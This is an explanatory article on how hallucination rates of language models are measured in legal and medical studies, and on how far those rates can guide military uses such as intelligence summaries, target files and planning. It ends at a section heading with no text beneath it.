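# Hallucination rates of language models in law and medicine as a guide to military specialist use

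## What a hallucination rate counts, and the military uses at issue

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, such as answers, summaries and drafts. Some of that text is false or cites sources that do not support it, but it reads as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination. Between 2023 and 2025 they measured how often it occurs in law and medicine, where a wrong answer can lose a case or harm a patient. Armed forces now use similar models to summarise intelligence and draft plans, but few published measurements cover that work. Whether the legal and medical rates can guide military use depends first on what they count.

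### How a language model produces false text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes a language model mathematically as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or other strings of characters. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first fit these probabilities to a very large body of writing (pretraining) and then adjust the model so that it answers questions usefully (post-training). Both "sandwich" and "salad" are good predictions after "tuna", but either may be false as a statement about what a particular person had for lunch.

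In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can easily learn the format of a birthday from text because the format follows a pattern, but no pattern determines a particular person's date. According to their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

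Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to fitting a model to the distribution of language. They warn against blaming "autocomplete", because the errors would also arise in a system that did not work word by word. Post-training could in principle remove many of them by teaching the model to say that it does not know. But most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so developers who tune their models to do well on tests end up with models that guess.

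### Hallucination, fabrication, correctness, groundedness

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as sound but that is false or not supported by the source it cites or was given. A fabrication is a hallucination that names something that does not exist, such as a court case, a paper, a clinical finding or a cargo. Giving the wrong date for a real treaty is a hallucination but not a fabrication.

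The definition combines two tests. A statement is correct if it is true, and grounded if the source that the model cited or was given supports it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, uses the same two tests and counts a response as hallucinated if it fails either.

An answer can be grounded in its source and still be incorrect. Suppose a port report written on Monday lists a freighter at its berth, and the freighter sails on Tuesday. On Wednesday an analyst gives the report to a model and asks where the ship is. If the model's answer places the ship at its berth, the answer is faithful to the report but wrong, because the report is outdated. An answer can also be correct but ungrounded, as when a model names the right cargo and cites a document that never mentions it. Magesh and colleagues describe a legal example of a grounded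 but incorrect answer. One tool's answer to a question on abortion law relied on a genuine and still valid case, which described an older ruling that the Supreme Court had since overturned.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). They count only text that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. If a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games, it makes a factual error under this definition but does not hallucinate. The model that put the freighter at its berth did not hallucinate under this definition either. The definition is reasonable for engineers, who need to know whether to fix the model or update its documents. The broader definition is more useful for a commander sending a boarding party,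 because the ship is gone whichever kind of error the model made.

Many papers use the terms "faithfulness" and "factuality", which are close to groundedness and correctness. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source and factuality as correspondence to real-world knowledge. Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists do, and mark an answer as misgrounded if it faithfully reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction. Sellers have sometimes defined hallucination much more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Magesh and colleagues found the claim true only in that the links led to real documents. A tool could meet that standard even if the documents were irrelevant to its answers.

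### Units and denominators

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated units divided by the number of units checked. The unit may be an answer, a sentence, a claim or a citation, and the rate can't be interpreted without knowing which. For example, if a model gets 1% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, about 39% of its 50-claim reports (1 − 0.99^50) would contain at least one error. If it gets 5% of its claims wrong, about 92% of those reports would.

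Errors in real reports tend to cluster, so the share of flawed reports is below 39%. The average is still half an error per report, but the errors are in fewer reports. If every flawed report contained five errors, only 10% of reports would be flawed. It is less clear how strongly errors cluster. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) broke long answers into single facts, marked each as supported or not, and looked for correlation along the sequence. An unsupported fact was more likely to be followed by another, but the effect was weak and faded almost at once.

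*From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested the link between early and later errors by intervention. When the experimenters replaced an early false statement with the correct fact and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different false statement reduced later errors about as much, so the falsity of the first statement cannot be the only reason later ones are wrong. For reports whose errors cluster, the figure that assumes independent errors is best read as an upper bound, and how far it lies above the true value is unknown.

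Published results show how much the unit matters. In the system card released with GPT-5 in 2025, which describes the model's testing, OpenAI scored ChatGPT answers, with web browsing on, in two ways.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
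| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Per claim, o3 has a slightly lower error rate than GPT-4o, but per response its rate is higher. With about nine claims per response and 12.7% of them wrong, roughly 70% of o3's responses would contain at least one error if errors were independent. The rate in the response column is lower than that. Part of the difference may be due to errors clustering in the same responses, but the response column counts only major errors, so we can't tell from the two columns how much.

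Hallucination rates can also differ in their denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 difficult questions in fields that include law and health. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that were wrong, partly right or withheld. Because this excludes correct answers, it measures how often a model errs when it lacks the right answer. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, which is the figure comparable to an ordinary error rate.

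Readers who miss this can badly misread the rates reported for current models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs AA-Omniscience, reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch post for Astra at first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed within the day, according to Fortune (2026). By the autumn the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised question set, was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

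A hallucination rate depends as much on the choice of questions as on how errors are counted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports errors per claim and per response, on sets of prompts that the company picked because models tend to fail on them. One set consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on these sets. That reduction is informative, but the error rates themselves apply only to hard questions, and OpenAI cautions that they do not show how often errors occur in everyday use.

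### Closed-book answering, retrieval and abstention

In closed-book answering, the model is given no documents and relies on what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues use the example of asking for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. The training data probably contains that date many times, but it may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, and the model can still produce a realistic-looking year. AA-Omniscience is entirely closed-book. Such tests give some indication of the general knowledge a model brings to a task, but little of its accuracy on last night's classified reporting, which is not in the training data of any publicly trained model.

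Retrieval means searching a database for relevant passages and giving them to the model with the question, so that it can answer from them. The search may return documents that are irrelevant or out of date, and the model may misread a good one or fall back on what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues found that retrieval reduced hallucination in legal research but did not eliminate it. Retrieval also lets a reader compare the answer with the passages behind it. This comparison tests groundedness, which is whether the passages support the answer, so it would not catch the error about the freighter that had sailed.

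Abstention means declining to answer or responding that the answer is not known. Abstaining more often can lower a model's hallucination rate even if the model answers no more questions correctly. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts answers into aligned with the facts, hallucinated and abstained. Two small models in the test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave aligned answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on fewer than 3%. Frequent abstention can also make a model less useful. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions in the same test, and an analyst with a deadline may stop consulting a tool that so often gives no answer. Hallucination rates should therefore be reported together with abstention rates.

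### The military tasks

Five uses of language models are at issue:

- summarising reporting, which means condensing many incoming reports into a short account
- answering questions over holdings, the documents and intercepts that a unit or agency has stored
- drafting intelligence reports in the standard format for circulation
- assembling target files, which gather what a force knows about a person or place it may strike
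- proposing courses of action, the planning options that say which forces do what, to which target and when.

These uses are real. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's reporting that an American analyst queried a chatbot about a Chinese ship and then used AI to draft a false report. All five tasks produce sentences that can be true or false, though a course of action is partly a recommendation. "Move the battalion north" is neither true nor false, but a model can be wrong that the northern bridge will carry the battalion's vehicles.

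Hallucination rates do not apply to image recognition and target-scoring systems, because these systems do not write claims or cite sources. An image recognition system labels objects in a picture, and its accuracy figures count missed objects and false alarms. A target-scoring system ranks people or places by how closely they match a profile, and its error rate is the share of flagged people or places that do not actually fit. A published accuracy of 90% for either kind of system is therefore no evidence about hallucination. A single target file can still combine their output with a language model's. If the language model faithfully copies a wrong label from an image system, its summary is grounded but incorrect.

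### Borrowed figures

Researchers have measured hallucination rates for legal and medical tasks that look similar to some of these military uses, but few for military work itself. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted benchmarking studies of language models on a public preprint server. The yearly number rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and only about 2% concerned defence, mostly text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. The search was simple and could not cover classified testing, but the shortage it found explains why people who want a number for military use borrow one from other fields. The question is how well a rate measured on legal or clinical work predicts the errors of a similar model in intelligence analysis and targeting.

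A vendor-sponsored 2024 article in Breaking Defense, *For artificial intelligence to be mission-critical, it must hallucinate less*, loosely applies a borrowed hallucination rate to military AI. The article, which promotes a verification product from the AI company Primer, credits researchers at Carnegie Mellon University with finding that models commonly hallucinate in as many as "1 in every 10 responses", but doesn't name their study. It then says "that 10-percent error rate" is holding back AI in the US Defense Department. It names no military task on which anyone measured the 10%, though it later acknowledges that the rate depends on the data and the questions.

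It also does not give the length of a response. If a response is a whole intelligence report, one report in ten contains a hallucination. If a response is a short answer with a single claim, and an analyst combines 50 of them into a report, more than 99% of reports would contain at least one hallucination, assuming errors are independent. Primer's advertised improvement to 0.1% is ambiguous in the same way, and could mean one flawed report in a thousand or about one in twenty.

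## Fabricated cases and false statements of law

In 2023 a Manhattan lawyer filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that ChatGPT had largely written. The judge found "bogus judicial decisions" in it, with bogus quotes and citations, according to *Hallucinating Law* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. One brief can't show how often language models get the law wrong, so researchers at Stanford and Yale measured the rate. Unlike the Breaking Defense article, their studies supply a stated task, a unit and an answer key.

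### Questions about randomly chosen cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models (OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2) more than 800,000 questions about American federal cases. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. All the questions were closed-book.

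The questions covered 14 tasks. The easiest were stating whether a case exists and naming the court that decided it, its citation and the opinion's author. Harder tasks, such as quoting the opinion or stating whether the court affirmed or reversed the ruling below, required some knowledge of what the opinion says. The hardest included judging whether two cases agree and stating what a court held.

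Nine of the tasks used court records as the answer key. Legal databases list each case's court, author, citation and outcome in tables, so the researchers could check a model's answers against them automatically. The hallucination rate was the share of answers that did not match. Abstentions did not count as hallucinations but stayed in the denominator, so these rates are comparable to ordinary error rates, unlike those of AA-Omniscience.

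No table lists the answers to the other five tasks, such as stating a case's central holding. For these, the researchers asked a model the same question twice, with some randomness in its output, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was a hallucination. The resulting rates are lower bounds, because a model that repeats the same mistake passes the test. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the central holding of 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases.

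Across all the tasks with an answer key, models hallucinated least about the Supreme Court and most about district courts. GPT-4's results, with three example answers in each prompt, show that individual tasks did not always follow this pattern:

| GPT-4 hallucination rate | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion | 80% | 96% | 92% |
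| A case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| The case's own citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |

The top row partly reflects the number of possible answers. The question included the case's citation, which is enough to identify a Supreme Court case because that court's opinions are published in their own series of volumes. For lower courts, the model had to choose among 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts.

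Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the network of citations between cases. The models hallucinated less about more central cases, and for three of the four models hallucinations dropped sharply only above about the 90th percentile, probably because training text discusses famous cases far more often. The models did worst on the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases. Among the courts of appeals, they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential.

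Several of the rates mean little unless the reader knows the form of the question. All four models were wrong about half the time when asked whether a court affirmed or reversed, which is about what random guessing would give. The same error rate would show considerable knowledge if the task were to name the correct court out of 94 district courts. GPT-3.5 was wrong less than 3% of the time when asked whether a case exists, but it tended to answer yes about any case, and the main test contained only real ones. Llama 2 was wrong every time on the same question when its prompt included examples.

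Prompting could also change a model's hallucination rate. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, its rate was 0% without examples and 100% when the prompt included three example questions and answers. GPT-3.5 most likely declined to answer without the examples and invented quotations with them, since seeing examples would not make a model lose the ability to quote thousands of opinions correctly.

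All four models were also overconfident. The researchers estimated a model's confidence by sampling ten answers to a question and checking how often they agreed with its main answer. GPT-4 hallucinated least, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 19 percentage points, compared with about 6 for PaLM 2.

Publications report three different ranges of hallucination rates from this work. The January 2024 preprint tested three models, with rates from 69% for GPT-3.5 to 88% for Llama 2. The researchers then added GPT-4, at 58%, making the range 58% to 88%. Both ranges combine results from the tasks that have an answer key. Magesh and colleagues, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), cite the same work as finding 58% to 82%. Neither explains the upper figure, which is below Llama 2's rate, so 58% to 88% is the range to use. All four models date from 2023, so their rates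 should not be used as estimates for current models.

### Commercial research tools

Dahl and colleagues' test resembles an analyst asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar ship. Lawyers can also buy tools that search a legal database before answering, which is closer to an analyst using a tool that searches an agency's holdings. In spring 2024 Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They compared the tools with GPT-4, which had no documents to search.

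The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the evaluation, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools had already failed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

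People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They marked an answer as accurate if it was correct and grounded. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations for their key points, as incomplete, not as hallucinated. Another grader, who had not seen the original labels, regraded 48 answers and chose the same label for 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
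|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column is calculated from the others and shows the effect of abstention. Ask Practical Law AI appears as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column, but mainly because it rarely gave a complete answer. The often-quoted range of 17% to 33% is the spread across products, not the margin of error for any one product. With 202 questions, sampling error alone is about five points either way for a rate of 17%.

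GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval appears to have helped. But the comparison is not quite even, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have discouraged it from abstaining. When the two Thomson Reuters tools did give direct answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

The hallucination rates are measured per answer, and longer answers have more room for errors. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. If Westlaw's tool had made independent errors at Lexis+ AI's rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained a hallucination, so length could account for roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

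One of Lexis+ AI's errors shows how hard these mistakes can be to spot. The tool stated that a new section of Missouri law makes unauthorised sleeping and camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real, and the opinion does describe that law, but the answer left out that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in the same opinion. A reader who confirmed that the case existed and found the camping provision in the opinion would still have missed the error unless they read as far as the court's decision.

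Other errors were fabrications, such as a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In another answer, Westlaw's tool attributed a policy to a court when the defendant, the company behind the online game Second Life, had announced it. An intelligence summary could make the same mistake by presenting a source's claim as the agency's own finding.

Because the tools listed the documents they had retrieved, the researchers could often infer the cause of a hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the search had returned relevant documents. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Agreeing with a user's false premise contributed to no more than 6% of hallucinations for any of the three tools.

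### The dispute over the results

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not cover Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. The only Thomson Reuters product it covered was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides, templates and articles by the company's own lawyers rather than the general body of case law. The legal technology blog LawSites reported that critics considered a comparison with Lexis+ AI unfair.

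One of the study's example questions was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. Ginsburg did not dissent, but Ask Practical Law AI gave her views on international copyright as the reason, according to Stanford HAI. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to the Westlaw tool, which answered that she had not dissented.

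Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not built for. The researchers replied that they had asked the company three times for access to the Westlaw tool and been refused. The company then granted access, and they ran their questions on the tool in late May. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool, which critics had wanted in the study, gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

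The retest settled the objection about the product but left open whether the questions were typical. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate than the study had, and that the researchers had taken a wider view of what counts as a hallucination. He added that LexisNexis had released an improved version in late April, after the tests. The company still advertised the favourable part of the results in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which promotes a rate of accurate answers more than three times that of Ask Practical Law AI.

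### Hard questions and ordinary ones

Thomson Reuters' 90% and the study's 42% could both be right. The study's figure excludes incomplete answers as well as hallucinated ones, so the error rate to compare with Thomson Reuters' implied 10% is closer to 33% than to 58%. The questions also differed. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones, because lawyers most need research on those. They state that their rate does not estimate how often the tools hallucinate across all legal queries. They wanted to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and failures on hard questions were enough for that.

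A tool's overall hallucination rate is the average of its rates on each kind of question, weighted by how often people ask that kind. Suppose a tool hallucinates on 40% of hard questions and 5% of routine ones. Its overall rate is 22.5% on a test where half the questions are hard, but 8.5% in an office where one in ten is hard. Only the vendors know what mix of questions lawyers ask these tools, so outsiders cannot convert the published rates into rates for ordinary use.

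Dahl and colleagues' rates have a similar limit. Their sample was balanced across years and places, so it represents published cases rather than the questions people ask about them. Lawyers presumably ask more often about well-known cases, on which the models did better.

But ordinary use is not always easier than a test. In Magesh and colleagues' study, accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise, and hallucinations were also common on general research questions, so the trick questions do not explain the results. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer often describe their problem in lay terms or start from a misconception, which may produce more hallucinations than the researchers' questions did. The hallucination rate for a military user could likewise be higher or lower than the test rate, depending on how many of the questions concern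 obscure units and recent events.

### Products and models since 2024

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published more recent results in *VLAIR* (October 2025). It tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law, and compared them with lawyers doing the research by traditional means. Accuracy, which made up half of the total score, required an answer to be substantively correct with no incorrect elements.

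All four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to a press release about Alexi on Business Wire. Alexi's shortfall of 20% was smaller than the lawyers' 29% on the same questions, though on its own it would look like a reason not to use the tool. Neither Dahl and colleagues nor Magesh and colleagues compared the models with lawyers answering the same questions, so their rates cannot be used to tell whether lawyers would have done better.

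The Vals figures do not update the 2024 rates for Lexis and Westlaw because the market leaders were absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withhold poor results, the published ones will look better than the market as a whole. The tools also still struggled with questions that span several jurisdictions or ask for specific citations, as *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes.

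General-purpose models have improved since then, as OpenAI's August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. Newer legal benchmarks such as *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) and *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) test the detection of hallucinations rather than how often a product generates them.

Writers still quote the 2024 rates as if they were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) states in the present tense that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%". Those rates come from testing three products, as they stood in spring 2024, on 202 difficult questions. Even within law, quoting them as current extends them to two years of new models and products that the test did not cover.

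### Invented citations in court

Better models have not kept false law out of court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in April 2026 for AI hallucinations in a court filing. That same month, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued an opinion in *United States v. Farris* (2026) about a brief drafted with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform.

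John Farris was appealing a sentence that the trial court had increased because of his leadership role in drug trafficking. A staff member for his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, uploaded documents from the case to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges grew suspicious when they saw that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that appeared in none of the cited sources, although the sources were real. The brief also stated that the court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld that increase.

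The Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the case, denied payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. The judges used the word "hallucinations" only for made-up cases. But a quotation that exists nowhere is also a fabrication, and the false account of *Washington* is a hallucination too under Magesh and colleagues' definition. The court cited their study to warn that tools from trusted legal providers can also be inaccurate.

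Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI.

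The list therefore grew about 17-fold in 17 months. Its length depends on how many filings people draft with AI, what share of those filings contain hallucinated material, and what share of the flawed filings a court notices and writes about, so this growth does not mean that models became 17 times less reliable. Suppose people draft 100,000 filings with AI, 2% are flawed, and courts write about a tenth of the flawed ones. The list gains 200 cases. If AI use then rises to 400,000 filings while the flawed share halves to 1%, and courts still write about a tenth of the flawed ones, the list gains 400 cases, twice as many as before.

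Nobody knows the true figures, but AI use in court is clearly widespread. Stanford HAI reports that Daniel Ho, a co-author of both Stanford studies, found signs of it in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases. The count could also rise without any change in the models as judges and opposing lawyers become more aware of the problem.

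The list is also a poor guide to which errors are most common. Most of its entries involve fake citations, which a court can expose by looking up the case. A real case with a misreported holding, as in *Byrd*, can go unnoticed unless somebody reads the opinion. Charlotin does not claim to track every fake citation, and describes the full number as "necessarily wider". A tally of publicised military errors, such as the false report about the Chinese ship, would likewise omit the mistakes that nobody noticed and the number of AI-assisted reports that analysts produced without incident.

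## Invented clinical facts and references

The legal studies mostly tested answers to questions about the law. Medical researchers have tested many kinds of work, so their results show how strongly a hallucination rate depends on the task. Large models usually invent least when they condense a record they are given, and far more when they list references from memory, describe a scan or respond to a question that contains a false detail. Even for summaries of medical texts, a review of 30 studies found reported rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies.

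### References from memory

Heydari and Alavi note in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026) that an article on ChatGPT in medical education highlighted invented scientific references in 2023. Other early studies found hallucination rates above 50% in some medical writing tasks, according to Seifi and Seyfi's *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026). Those rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are out of date.

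On 10 March 2026 Seifi and Seyfi asked three newer models for ten recent journal references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with strokes and other acute brain conditions. They turned off web search, told the models to use only their training data and warned them not to fabricate references. Two specialists, who didn't know which model had produced each reference, looked up all 300 in PubMed and other databases. The specialists gave the same score to 95% of the references.

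| Model | Any error | Major error or nonexistent | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |
| All three | 55.0% | 40% | 28.3% |

The 55% includes small errors, such as a misspelt author name or a wrong page number, which would rarely stop a reader from finding the paper. The fabrication rate is 28.3%. The choice of column matters most for GPT-5.3, which had almost as high a rate of any error as Grok-4 but invented about half as many references.

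References in the same answer tended to be good or bad together. For example, Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on pressure inside the skull but nine of its ten on brain monitoring. The 300 references therefore carry less information than 300 independent ones. When Seifi and Seyfi allowed for this, the difference between Grok-4's 50% and GPT-5.3's 27% was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V3 was still clearly better than both.

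A missing identifier was a warning sign that a reference was invented, but an unreliable one. Papers usually have a DOI (a permanent link) or a PubMed number, and the models left out both for 54% of the invented references and 14% of the accurate ones. All eight of DeepSeek-V3's invented references had an identifier, and three of the 85 invented references had one that led to a real publication.

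These rates apply to models answering without web search. Seifi and Seyfi used the ordinary paid web interfaces because most clinicians do, but a clinician who leaves web search on is doing a different task. *Configuration over content* tested one widely used model and found that its settings explained invented references better than the question's complexity did. An analyst whose model cannot search is working in conditions closer to those of Seifi and Seyfi's test.

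### Summaries of supplied records

When a model summarises a record, its input contains the facts. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes. Each of the 18 experiments used 25 notes based on transcripts of mock medical consultations. GPT-4 wrote the notes in all but one experiment, in which clinicians wrote them.

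Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The researchers classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted something in the consultation. Most negations appeared in the plan, the section that often tells colleagues or the patient what to do next.

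At a rate of 1.47% per sentence and an average of 29 sentences per note, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination if the errors were independent. The true share is probably lower, because the errors were concentrated in particular experiments. In one, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes written this way contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. With one of the best prompts, 25 notes contained only three.

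The three-error result is probably optimistic. Asgari and colleagues refined their prompts on the same consultations they used for scoring, so the best prompt may do worse on new consultations. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts.

Hallucinations were also infrequent in a test of a more recent model. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues, in which physicians found hallucinations in 2 of 100 clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. With so few summaries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. The physicians also found that 25 of the summaries left out relevant information.

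Hallucination rates do not count omissions, which can mislead a reader just as badly. GPT-4 omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences in Asgari and colleagues' study, more than twice its hallucination rate, though the two rates have different denominators. Doctors judged 17% of the omissions to be major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations.

Research abstracts are shorter and more uniform than patient records. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a newsletter for doctors that uses OpenAI models to summarise clinical trials. One reviewer compared 30 summaries from autumn 2025 with the published abstracts, checking seven items in each, such as the number of patients and the treatment being compared. Error rates ranged from 0% to 6.7% across the items, with four errors in 210 checks overall, or about 2%. If each error was in a different summary, 13% of the summaries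 contained one.

Small models did much worse on a more specialised task. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, trained seven models on 1,900 German reports on thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. The models then wrote the concluding summary for another 100 reports. A junior radiologist checked the summaries by the four best models and consulted a senior colleague about discrepancies. Between 23% and 25% of the summaries by each of those four models contained a hallucination.

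Nearly half of these hallucinations put the blocked vessel on the wrong side of the body, and almost a third named the wrong vessel. In one case a patient had bled during the procedure, but all four models left out the bleeding and stated that there had been no complication. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. Armed forces may also run small models on their own computers, and for them this result could be a better guide than Gemini's 2%.

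The language of the record can also matter. In a test reported in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, an open model extracted 997 clinical clues from Korean interview notes, and the notes did not support 301 of them (30.2%). The rate fell to 13.4% when the model worked from English translations. Some errors were mistranslations, such as "grandmother" for "mother". Others were plausible additions, such as disturbed sleep in a patient with depression. An agency that summarises foreign-language intercepts could see a similar difference.

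Hospitals have met the same problem in working systems. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a Taiwanese tool for nurses' handover notes whose model, in testing, sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers tightened the prompts and required nurses to confirm every note, but still judged the risk unacceptable for vital signs. The tool now displays those numbers directly from the hospital's system, and the model handles only text. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations in discharge summaries at a Japanese hospital. Ten were major under Asgari and colleagues' criteria, including five of the six fabrications.

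### Clinicians' own errors

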